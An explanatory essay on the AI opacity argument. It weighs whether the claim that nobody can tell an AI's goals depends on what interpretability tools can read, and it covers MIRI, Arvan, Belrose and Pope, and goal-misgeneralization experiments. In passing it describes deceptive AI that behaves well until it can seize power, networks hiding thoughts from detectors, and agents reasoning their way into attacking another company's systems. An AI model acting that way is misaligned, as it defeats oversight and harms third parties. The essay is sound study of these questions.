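# Does the claim that we cannot tell what goals an AI has depend on what interpretability can read?

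## The claim that nobody can tell what a network's goals are

The opacity argument is that because developers train modern AI systems rather than program them, nobody can tell what goals such a system has learned, so the goals may be dangerous without anyone knowing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented a version of it to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it.

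Part of the argument is a claim about what researchers can see inside an AI system. The field of interpretability tries to explain a system's behaviour from the numbers inside it, so its findings might refute or confirm the argument. Judging whether they could requires some knowledge of what those numbers are and how they got there.

### How training works

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in text or an image as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds through many layers, and produces an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the network as a web of connected nodes, where each weight is the strength of one connection. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a set of lessons for beginners, compares training to tuning the dials on a big machine.

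Take a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot. Its weights start out random. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program then compares this with the token that did come next and works out a penalty, the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token: about 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent, about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

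$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program then repeats this with each following stretch of text. *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the figures for one large model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on more than 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 38 septillion calculations (38 followed by 24 zeros).

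No part of this procedure specifies a goal. People write the code that does the arithmetic and choose the data and the loss, and gradient descent sets the weights. Chatbots then go through further training, which does reflect the developers' wishes. MIRI's essay *The Problem* describes the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as training a model to produce outputs that human evaluators would rate highly. A developer can reward honesty and punish rudeness this way, but the rating still applies to the model's outputs, and gradient descent makes whatever change to the weights improves the rating.

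### Numbers anyone can print

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, change with every input. Llama 3.1 405B turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers, so a 1,000-token text gives about 16.4 million activations at the first layer alone, and 126 layers of processing follow.

Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record every activation. Yudkowsky and Soares print the first thirty-two of the 16,384 weights that stand for the word "right", beginning with −0.00089, 0.0109 and 0.0010. Soares took two minutes and four seconds to read the thirty-two aloud. Reading the full list would take him more than seventeen hours, and he would know no more about what "right" means in Llama.

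The demonstration is vivid, but it shows only that people cannot understand the raw numbers by looking at them. Someone who spent seventeen hours reading out the pixel values of a photograph would not recognise the face it contains either. Whether some method could recover the numbers' meaning is a separate question.

Interpretability methods can sometimes explain a model's behaviour, up to a point. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a case in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of the supplement. Many models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, had collected statistics on which sentences most strongly excited each position in a smaller Llama model, and had trained a second AI to summarise the results in English. When its researchers asked the model which number was bigger, some of the strongest activations were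 associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 if they are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same repair in a five-line Python program would have been trivial. He compares trained networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* why trained networks are different. A few of a network's neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because the network packs in more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this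 superposition. Because of it, examining neurons one at a time will mostly fail, and researchers have to look for meaning in patterns spread over many neurons.

### What the argument means by a goal

An AI can have a goal, in the sense this argument uses, without having feelings or conscious wishes. In *Resources for Chapter 3* of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever the opponent does and makes a new plan if the opponent blocks its current one.

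A goal is what a system steers towards across many situations, including ones outside its training. Situations outside training matter most because several different goals could explain why an AI behaves well in every situation that resembles its training, and those goals would lead to different actions only in new situations.

MIRI acknowledges that systems like ChatGPT have not seemed particularly goal-directed, and connects this with their weakness at long projects. It expects systems to become more goal-directed as they get better at such projects, because finishing a project that lasts months requires returning to the objective after each obstacle. The argument is therefore mainly about systems more capable than those whose internals researchers have studied so far.

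### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares spread the argument over many pages. Besides the texts already mentioned, the wording below draws on two more pages of the supplement, *Why does gradient descent matter?* and *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Developers train AI systems and do not program them. The systems are "grown", not designed.
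2. What comes out of training is therefore "not something an engineer chose with purpose", and this holds for any goals the system has.
3. Good behaviour in training does not settle what those goals are, because "there are many ways to perform well in training".
4. Nobody can settle it by examining the system either. Developers have "no reliable way to spot early warning signs".
5. A very capable system will pursue its goals in situations that its training never covered, and most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people.
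6. So the goals of a very capable system may be dangerous, and we would not know.

Both sides accept the first premise, and people who build these systems accept much of the second. Amodei, whose company sells them, says in almost the same words as MIRI that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the process to gardening. You can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the plant works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, still described AI development as a kind of growing when VandeHei and Allen (2026) asked him about it in September 2026 for *Behind the Curtain*. Developers do have some influence, just as a gardener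 who cannot design a tomato still decides whether to plant tomatoes or beans.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third premise with the example of an AI that you train to paint your barn red. It may end up liking smooth, regular arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from you, and any of these would get the barn painted. Their real-world example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, yet people did not rush to donate when sperm and egg banks appeared. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, state the point more generally: a goal has many degrees of freedom that behaviour does not determine.

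A finite record of behaviour does fit more than one goal, but those goals need not be equally likely. Gradient descent may heavily favour some of them, and listing the possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. The evolutionary case is only one example, from a different process, and MIRI itself concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

The fourth premise, that nobody can tell what a network's goals are, needs more support than it usually gets. Its defenders often quote researchers such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". But Gao was talking about mechanism rather than goals. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI also quotes, compared our ignorance of what goes on in a complicated network to our ignorance of what goes on in a human brain. Yet people routinely judge each other's goals by watching and listening,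 without any neuroscience, so defenders of the premise need to explain why the same approach wouldn't work for AI.

MIRI argues that behaviour may not reveal a system's goals because the system may be deceptive. One that intends to seize power when it can may act just like a harmless one until it gets the chance. MIRI compares behavioural testing to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Amodei makes a similar comparison to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, which is not necessarily useless but is clearly unreliable. The worry has some basis in current systems, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

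Behaviour can still reveal a good deal about a network's goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen quote the reasoning one agent wrote as it worked: the exploit was outside the intended scope, but the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so it should continue. Investigators could read this reasoning plainly, but only after the attack, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

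Interpretability has little bearing on the fifth premise. MIRI defends it by arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, which puts a powerful system in conflict with the people who might interfere. The reply to the barn also applies to "most possible goals", because it matters how training selects among them. The conclusion is also weaker than MIRI's own conclusion that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Not knowing a system's goals is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that those goals are bad.

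### Where interpretability comes in

Research using probes, sparse autoencoders and alignment audits bears most directly on the fourth premise. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of active "features", each of which researchers take to stand for one concept. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours, and researchers often test their auditing methods on models in which colleagues have planted a flaw.

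If the argument that we cannot tell what goals an AI has depends on what interpretability tools can read, a good enough tool would defeat it, and the tools' failures would strengthen it. Whether it does may depend on what the argument is about, which could be developers' control over goals, today's tools, future tools, or what any evidence could establish.

The other question is whether generalists, meaning careful readers and forecasters without first-hand knowledge of the research, get the facts about these tools wrong. Outsiders can, as an example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false.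 But this example is weak evidence about careful forecasters with no stake in the answer, because Andreessen Horowitz is an investor and was arguing against regulation.

AI experts have given much higher estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. If the superforecasters' estimates are low because they overrate what researchers can read inside a network, correcting that mistake should narrow the gap. If the argument does not depend on such readings, the disagreement must have another cause.

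## Finding which versions of the claim depend on interpretability results

The claim that nobody can tell what goals an AI has can mean four different things:

- The choice version: training does not let developers choose which goal a network learns.
- The present version: no tool available today can read a network's goals.
- The future version: tools will not be able to read the goals of much more capable systems in time.
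- The in-principle version: no amount of evidence could establish what a network's goals are.

One sentence can contain two versions of the claim. In item 17 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a general way to get particular inner properties into a system, "or verify that they're there". A perfect tool for reading a system's properties would solve the verification problem, but it would not give us a general way to choose them.

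We can test how much each version of the claim depends on interpretability by comparing two extreme cases. In the first, tools correctly describe what any network steers towards, even in situations it has never encountered. In the second, tools reveal nothing, and researchers have only inputs and outputs to go on. Neither case is realistic, but if a conclusion is the same in both, no interpretability finding between them is likely to change it.

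### Reading goals today

Item 25 of *AGI Ruin* makes only the present version of the claim: "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices". Yudkowsky writes that graphs of where a network directs its attention don't help if you need to know whether it was planning to kill you. People who favour interpretability as a remedy describe the same problem more calmly. According to *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), opacity makes it difficult to know whether a model's decisions come from sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals.

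The present version of the claim is false if interpretability tools can read everything in a network, but it isn't necessarily true if they can read nothing. Researchers could still learn something about the network's goals from its behaviour, including the reasoning it writes out. To prove this version, someone would have to show both that every probe and sparse autoencoder fails and that behaviour is too poor a guide to the network's goals.

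The present version therefore depends wholly on facts about current methods, and it can go out of date. What Yudkowsky wrote about the tools of 2022 may not be true of the tools of 2026. Some statements of it are also too strong for any recent year. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* compares looking inside a network to looking at a homomorphically encrypted computation without the key. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, and cryptographers design it so that an outsider can find no meaning in the computation. But Transluce did find meaning in Llama's activations when it traced the 9.11 mistake to dates and Bible verses. The essay also acknowledges that there has been some interpretability research. Networks are partly readable, and the dispute is over whether the readable part includes goals.

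### Choosing goals in training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, state the choice version mathematically. They name a belief that they think machine learning researchers often hold without examining it, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: that training produces a model which really does satisfy the objective its developers specified. Let $J$ be that objective, measured over every situation the model will meet after release, with lower values being better. Let $b$ be the best possible function, $c$ the best one that a network of this design could compute, $s$ the one such a network would compute if it scored as well as possible on the training data, and $m$ the model that training delivers. The gap between $m$ and $b$ is the sum of three errors:

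$$
J(m)-J(b) = A + E + O
$$

The approximation error, $A = J(c)-J(b)$, arises because a finite network cannot compute every function. The optimisation error, $O = J(m)-J(s)$, arises because training stops before it finds the best weights. The estimation error, $E = J(s)-J(c)$, matters most for goals. It arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will face, and many functions that fit the sample go wrong outside it. In an example from Maier and colleagues, a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs may associate leaves with insects and fail when an insect sits on something else.

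The mathematics shows that developers cannot guarantee a goal, but not that they have no influence over it. One misclassified picture is enough to break the assumption, so it fails for every real model, and it would fail even for a model that wanted exactly what its developers want but occasionally miscounted. MIRI treats control as a matter of degree in the title of a more recent page, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*.

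Yudkowsky has a separate reason for thinking that training controls goals less well than it controls skills. He argues in item 21 that when a network has a wrong belief, its predictions come out wrong, the loss rises and gradient descent corrects the belief. A goal that leads to the right behaviour in every training case but the wrong behaviour elsewhere never raises the loss, so nothing corrects it. If he is right, a system could come to understand the world very well while keeping whatever goals training happened to give it.

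None of this involves reading a network, so the choice version is true whether tools can read nothing or everything. Seeing a goal after training doesn't mean that anyone chose it. But the choice version would matter much less if developers had a perfect reading tool, because they could discard a network with a bad goal, or train it further and look again. A plant breeder similarly cannot choose which mutations appear in a tray of seedlings, but gets useful plants by looking at the seedlings and throwing most of them away. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, goes further in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026). He writes that if researchers solved interpretability, they could switch off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, and watch it at work with something like a near-perfect brain scan. Switching parts off takes more than reading, though, since researchers might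 be able to see a harmful part without being able to remove it.

How much the choice version loses depends on how good the tool is and how often training produces an acceptable goal. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one training run in a hundred produces an acceptable goal, and that the tool passes every acceptable network but misses one bad goal in ten. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 acceptable networks and 99 of the 990 bad ones would pass, so only about 9 per cent of the networks that pass would be acceptable. If half of all runs produced an acceptable goal, 500 acceptable networks and 50 bad ones would pass, and the figure would be about 91 per cent. An imperfect tool is therefore of little use for choosing a network when training rarely produces an acceptable goal, because most of the networks that pass can still be bad.

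### Reading goals in time

Soares holds the future version of the claim. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* he grants that people can probably work out what is going on inside AI systems, and should eventually learn enough from this to align them. He says developers' access to the weights is a reason for hope. But he thinks interpretability research is slow, and he worries that developers will learn from it how to make systems more capable before they learn how to make them safe. If so, progress in interpretability would also reduce the time left for interpretability research.

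Some interpretability researchers doubt that the tools will be good enough, though they don't share Soares's wider view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues against the view, which he says he used to hold, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. Ball quotes Olah as saying that a large part of what goes on in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". This would be a serious problem for anyone looking for goals, because a tool that explained 95 per cent of a network could miss a dangerous goal in the remaining 5 per cent.

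If today's tools could read everything in today's models, the future version of the claim would be much less plausible, but it could still be true. The systems that worry Soares do not exist yet, and they may differ from current ones in ways that make the tools useless. If today's tools could read nothing, the future version would gain support, though a young field can improve quickly. A single result on a single model is therefore weak evidence about it. A better test is whether a method that worked on one generation of models keeps working on the next, and how long researchers need to catch up when it doesn't. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire claims that larger models have neurons that are easier to recognise. If that holds up, it would be the right kind of evidence, because it concerns the direction of the trend across models.

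### Arvan's argument that no evidence could be enough

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, claims to have proved the in-principle version. He published the argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 and explained it to general readers the following January in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. It runs roughly like this:

1. People can give a language model endlessly many prompts and put it in endlessly many situations, so there is no practical limit to the number of functions it might have learned. (A function, here, is a rule that fixes a response to every situation.)
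2. Whatever evidence researchers collect, from tests or from the model's internals, covers a tiny part of those situations.
3. Among the functions that fit the evidence, some are harmless and others are not.
4. So researchers cannot establish which function a model has learned until it does harm.

His example is a pair of functions. The first is "tell humans the truth", and the second is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie from then on. Everything the model did before that moment would fit both.

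Arvan draws on Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue. Arvan also draws on a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. All the sums a person has ever done fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition up to some number the person has never reached and gives 5 beyond it.

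Arvan's date has passed without a language model seizing power. This doesn't weaken his argument, since anyone can write down a new function with a later date. But because we can write such a function for every year, its existence alone gives us little reason to expect the change it describes, just as nobody expects emeralds to turn blue on any of those dates.

The argument also applies to people. Everything your dentist has done so far fits the hypothesis that she is honest and the hypothesis that she is honest only until she gains power equally well. Arvan accepts something close to this. He concludes that we can get adequate behaviour from AI only as we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour and reward good. But if his proof rules out interpretability, it also rules out this remedy. Police deter people only if they keep responding to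 the threat of punishment, and the evidence that they will also comes from a limited set of past situations. That evidence fits "responds to punishment" and "responds to punishment until 2030" equally well.

He could answer that we know far more about people, because humans have held power many times under observation and no language model has ever held power over humanity. That is a good reason to trust safety tests less, but it is a difference in how much evidence we have, and more evidence could reduce it. An argument that rests on this difference is therefore a present or future version of the claim and no longer a proof.

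The second step has a weakness of its own, because it counts a look at the internals as just a few more observations of behaviour. Imagine two short computer programs that print "true" every day. One of them contains an extra line telling it to print "false" from next January. Watching the screen will not distinguish them before January, but reading the code will, today. A language model's weights also fix what it will compute for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. Nor are the possible prompts really endless for a given model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$ prompts of full length. No one could ever test them all, but a finite object in the developers' possession settles the response to each one. Finding the extra line in a network may be extremely hard, because a network has no lines. Still,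 that is a practical difficulty. (If developers train the network again, its weights change, and they have to look again.)

Followers of Kripke would say that even the code doesn't determine which rule a machine is following, since we can always describe its workings as a faulty attempt to follow some other rule. They may be right, but someone worried about a takeover wants to know what the machine will do, and doesn't need to settle which rule it is following.

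In 2017, the blog Bayesian Investor criticized people for confusing what is hard to understand with what is impossible to know. Another blogger had imagined a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and is told that "it's impossible to find out even in principle". Bayesian Investor replied that you usually can find out, because the network's reason is a sum of perhaps a thousand terms. People reject that as an explanation because they want one that fits in their heads and matches ordinary words. The tax code is hard to understand in much the same way, but nobody calls it unknowable. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers likewise treats reading an AI's beliefs and desires as a research problem. He challenges researchers to achieve "thought logging", a record of a system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time, and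 assesses their progress so far. Even Yudkowsky, about as pessimistic as anyone in the debate, says in *AGI Ruin* that he is not calling any of the difficulties he describes impossible in principle.

Put through the test, the four versions come out as follows.

| Version | If tools read everything | If tools read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Still true, but developers can discard or retrain a network with a bad goal | Unchanged |
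| Present | False | True only if behaviour doesn't reveal goals either |
| Future | Much less plausible, if later systems resemble today's | More plausible, though tools may improve |
| In-principle | Arvan's argument excludes this case in advance | Unchanged |

### Whether an AI is a "white box"

In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed the idea that AI systems are opaque. They called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can inspect and change every number in them at almost no cost. Parents and teachers can't do this with a child's brain. If they could, Belrose and Pope argued, they could calculate exactly which changes to the brain's connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Most children turn out reasonably well even though parents have only example, reward and punishment to work with, so they argued that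 developers, who have better tools, should do better.

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose. His reply to them, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, proposes two statements that both sides could accept, because he was tired of arguing about the words "white box" and "black box". The first is that a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably says "apple" and not "banana" after a certain prompt might take decades of work, while an aeroplane's designers can find out much faster why it tends to pitch left in thin air. The second is that anyone training a language model can look at every weight and activation and run gradient descent on the weights, neither of which anyone can do with even a mouse brain.

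Belrose and Pope use "access" to mean being able to read the weights, change them, and calculate how a change would affect the loss, while their critics use it to mean knowing what the weights do. A developer can have full access in the first sense and almost none in the second. Byrnes is right that neither of his two statements is enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Saying that we have the weights doesn't answer the present version of the claim, nor is it a reply to Belrose and Pope that we don't understand them.

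Their better argument is against the choice version, and it does not require anyone to understand the network. If an AI were secretly plotting to kill you, they wrote, gradient descent would detect it. The parts of the network that did the plotting could be doing something useful, so training would gradually rebuild them into parts that improve performance, removing the bad goal even if no human ever knew it was there.

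Whether this works depends on whether the plotting does anything useful during training. Gradient descent uses only the loss, and two sets of weights that give the same outputs on all the training data have the same loss, so the outputs give no reason to move from one to the other. Plotting that takes up capacity without affecting the outputs could well disappear. But a system might behave well in training because it has a bad goal and works out that good behaviour serves that goal for now. Training would then tend to keep this reasoning, because it produces the behaviour that training rewards. How often training produces such a system is an empirical question that the point about access doesn't answer.

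Byrnes adds that a person can keep a secret desire for years and think millions of other thoughts without the brain erasing it. He guesses that the brain edits desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. This matters to him because he expects the most powerful future systems to work more like brains than like language models, and to keep learning as they act. An experiment on such a system would show what the system was like before the experiment. He asked Belrose and Pope to say that their essay would not apply if AI developed that way. Belrose refused in the comments and denied that their arguments depend on AI resembling a language model. She thinks it is enough for developers to align their systems with some kind of "white-box optimization" instead of relying on rewards and punishments or clever prompts.

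A tool that read goals would combine the two kinds of access. Developers could measure the inner property they care about, include it in the loss, and train for it with gradient descent. That would largely answer Yudkowsky's complaint, in item 17 of his list, that a loss function can act only on outward behaviour. Yudkowsky foresaw this plan and thinks it would go wrong.

### What Yudkowsky thinks reading would leave unsolved

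His objection to the plan is item 27 of *AGI Ruin*. If developers train a network not to set off a detector of "unaligned thoughts", the network can succeed by having fewer such thoughts or by having them in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both. In the invented example of the 1,000 runs, the tool missed one bad goal in ten, and training against it would tend to raise that fraction. A tool that could read everything would not have this problem, but every real tool will have it to some degree. Developers can reduce the problem by using a tool only to check the network after training, although discarding networks until one passes also mildly selects for networks whose bad goals the tool misses.

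In item 26, Yudkowsky considers what happens after a successful reading. If researchers learn that a medium-strength system is planning to kill us, he argues, they still won't know how to build a stronger one that isn't. If one company refuses to run its system, another may destroy the world two years later. This is an objection to relying on interpretability and doesn't support the claim that goals are unreadable. Yudkowsky may also underestimate what a clear reading could do, since governments and rival companies might respond quite differently to proof of a murderous plan than to a theoretical argument that one is likely.

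Yudkowsky writes in item 33 that the matrices are opaque, and also that what they contain is very likely "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thoughts even if we could see it. The second claim is a prediction about what good tools will find, so interpretability research can count against it.

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published an essay arguing that most neurons in large language models have one main function that people can recognise. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon welcomed the news, writing that "even Eliezer will have to lower his pdoom", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'…* (2026), Yudkowsky answered with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted him as lowering his estimate slightly.

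Yudkowsky's 2022 list would lead one to expect about this small a change. If Cammarata is right, items 25 and 33 look weaker, because there is more to see inside a network, and it is less alien, than Yudkowsky predicted. Items 26 and 27 are about what people would do if they could see inside a network well, and the essay gives Yudkowsky no reason to withdraw them. Critics can fairly object that evidence against him seems to weaken his position very little. But he published his other reasons four years before the essay, so he did not invent them to get around it.

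Byrnes is also pessimistic because he thinks that even if controlling an AI were technically easy, someone would probably build one with strong goals and let it loose, whether to make money, to win a war or just to see what happens. That could cause a catastrophe even if people knew exactly what its goals were. So someone could reject the opacity argument completely and still think the overall risk is high, and an argument for one of these claims isn't automatically an argument for the other.

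### From not knowing a goal to expecting a bad one

Suppose that the present version is true and nobody can read the goal of some very capable system. It doesn't follow that the goal is probably bad. Let $q$ be the probability that training gave the system a dangerous goal, $d$ the probability that developers would find and fix such a goal in time, and $r$ the probability that the system would succeed in doing great harm if they didn't. The risk from a dangerous goal is then

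$$
P(\text{harm}) = q\,(1-d)\,r .
$$

Opacity keeps $d$ close to zero, but we can't infer anything about $q$ from it. With $d$ at zero and $r$ at one half, the risk is 45 per cent if $q$ is 0.9 and 0.5 per cent if $q$ is 0.01, even though in both cases we know nothing about what is inside the particular system.

Pessimists therefore need a premise about $q$, and they supply one. In another essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares holds that minds that people grow do not care about what people ask them to care about. He expects that by default the outcomes an AI cares about will include nothing good, "like fun, love, art, beauty, or the light of consciousness". Barnett and Gillen reason that because behavioural training cannot specify an AI's final goals precisely, those goals are unlikely to align with ours. *AGI Ruin* combines two older ideas: orthogonality,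 the thesis that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the usual name for MIRI's point that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. On this argument, a capable AI that doesn't ultimately care about human welfare is very likely to want to disempower people, even if it has nothing against them.

It is consistent to say that nobody knows an AI's goals and that they will almost certainly be bad. You can have no idea which ticket will win a lottery and be nearly certain that it won't be yours. But you are certain because you know that there are millions of tickets and each has the same chance. Orthogonality implies only that there are a great many possible goals. Whether a good goal is as unlikely as your ticket winning depends on how training selects among them, and training on human writing and human ratings hardly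 gives every goal the same chance. Barnett and Gillen's "so" needs support here. A goal that developers didn't specify precisely can still be close to the one they wanted, and how close it must be to be safe is also disputed.

Maier and colleagues take the step in a more technical way. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to raise it. A school that pays teachers by test results may get higher marks and worse-educated children. In the worst case, which they call strong Goodhart, pushing the measure higher eventually makes the real outcome worse, possibly without limit. They argue that the gap between what developers want and what a model pursues is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. Since nobody can tell beforehand at what point the outcome will start to get worse, they treat strong Goodhart as the plausible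 default, and they add instrumental convergence to get from there to loss of control. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether instrumental convergence is inevitable. Not knowing where that point lies is a good reason not to push blindly, but it cannot support the claim that the gap is unlikely to be harmless, which is another claim about $q$.

Interpretability could help settle $q$ as well as $d$. If researchers could read the goals of even fairly weak networks, they could train several hundred in different ways and count how many had learned something other than what their developers intended. The count could support either side. It would be better evidence about how training selects among possible goals than the single case of human evolution, even if, as Yudkowsky would object, weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones.

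## Deciding what would count as reading a goal

To count how many networks have learned a bad goal, we need a way to tell whether a reading of a network's goal is correct. The obvious check is to compare the reading with what the network does, but several goals can fit the same behaviour.

### One action, several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function, which scores each possible action, and a planner, which turns the scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it. They had in mind an AI that watches people to work out what they want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

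Suppose an agent has two buttons in front of it. The green one feeds a cat and the red one does nothing. The agent presses green every time. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Score for green | Score for red | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the cat fed and is rational | +1 | −1 | Picks the higher score | Green |
| It wants the cat to go hungry and is anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Picks the lower score | Green |
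| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Presses green whatever the scores | Green |

If $R$ is the reward function and $p$ the planner, the behaviour is $p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann define the anti-rational planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward. It follows that

$$
(-p)(-R) = p(R).
$$

The two minus signs cancel in every situation, so watching the agent with more buttons or more cats doesn't help. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour if you are free to choose the planner.

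People usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, which is one reason nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any reasonable programming language, two extra minus signs barely lengthen the program, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one. They also argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than some absurd ones, because it must describe people's biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

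This result is less damaging than it looks, for the same reason that Kripke's puzzle is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation, which is what someone worried about a takeover wants to know. The ambiguity becomes a practical problem if the planner changes. For example, the cat would starve if developers made the anti-rational agent rational without changing its scores.

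Defining a goal as what a system steers towards also removes some of the ambiguity. An agent that reliably gets the cat fed, and finds another way when someone blocks the green button, is steering towards a fed cat. Chalmers treats something similar as part of what it means to desire. On his account, roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in a way that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this definition a normative assumption, because no observation of the agent could supply it. It is a sensible assumption, but every reading of a goal needs one like it.

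### The agent that ran past the coin

In practice, testers see only some of what a system would do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong, using agents trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently.

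A third possibility was that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

Another part of the same system suggested a different goal. Training had produced an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and a coin on the screen did not discernibly change it. Someone who read only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about where it went next.

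The researchers could tell these goals apart by behaviour, but only because they had thought of the alternatives and built levels in which the goals led to different moves. That is much harder when a system could have learned thousands of goals, most of which nobody has thought of. Looking inside the system would be most valuable in those cases, if it could reveal a goal the testers had not thought to test for.

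The same experiment qualifies the choice version of the opacity argument. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent can also learn the right goal by continuing to train on the new levels without information about their rewards. Developers can therefore influence which goal a network learns, at least when they know which goals they need to separate.

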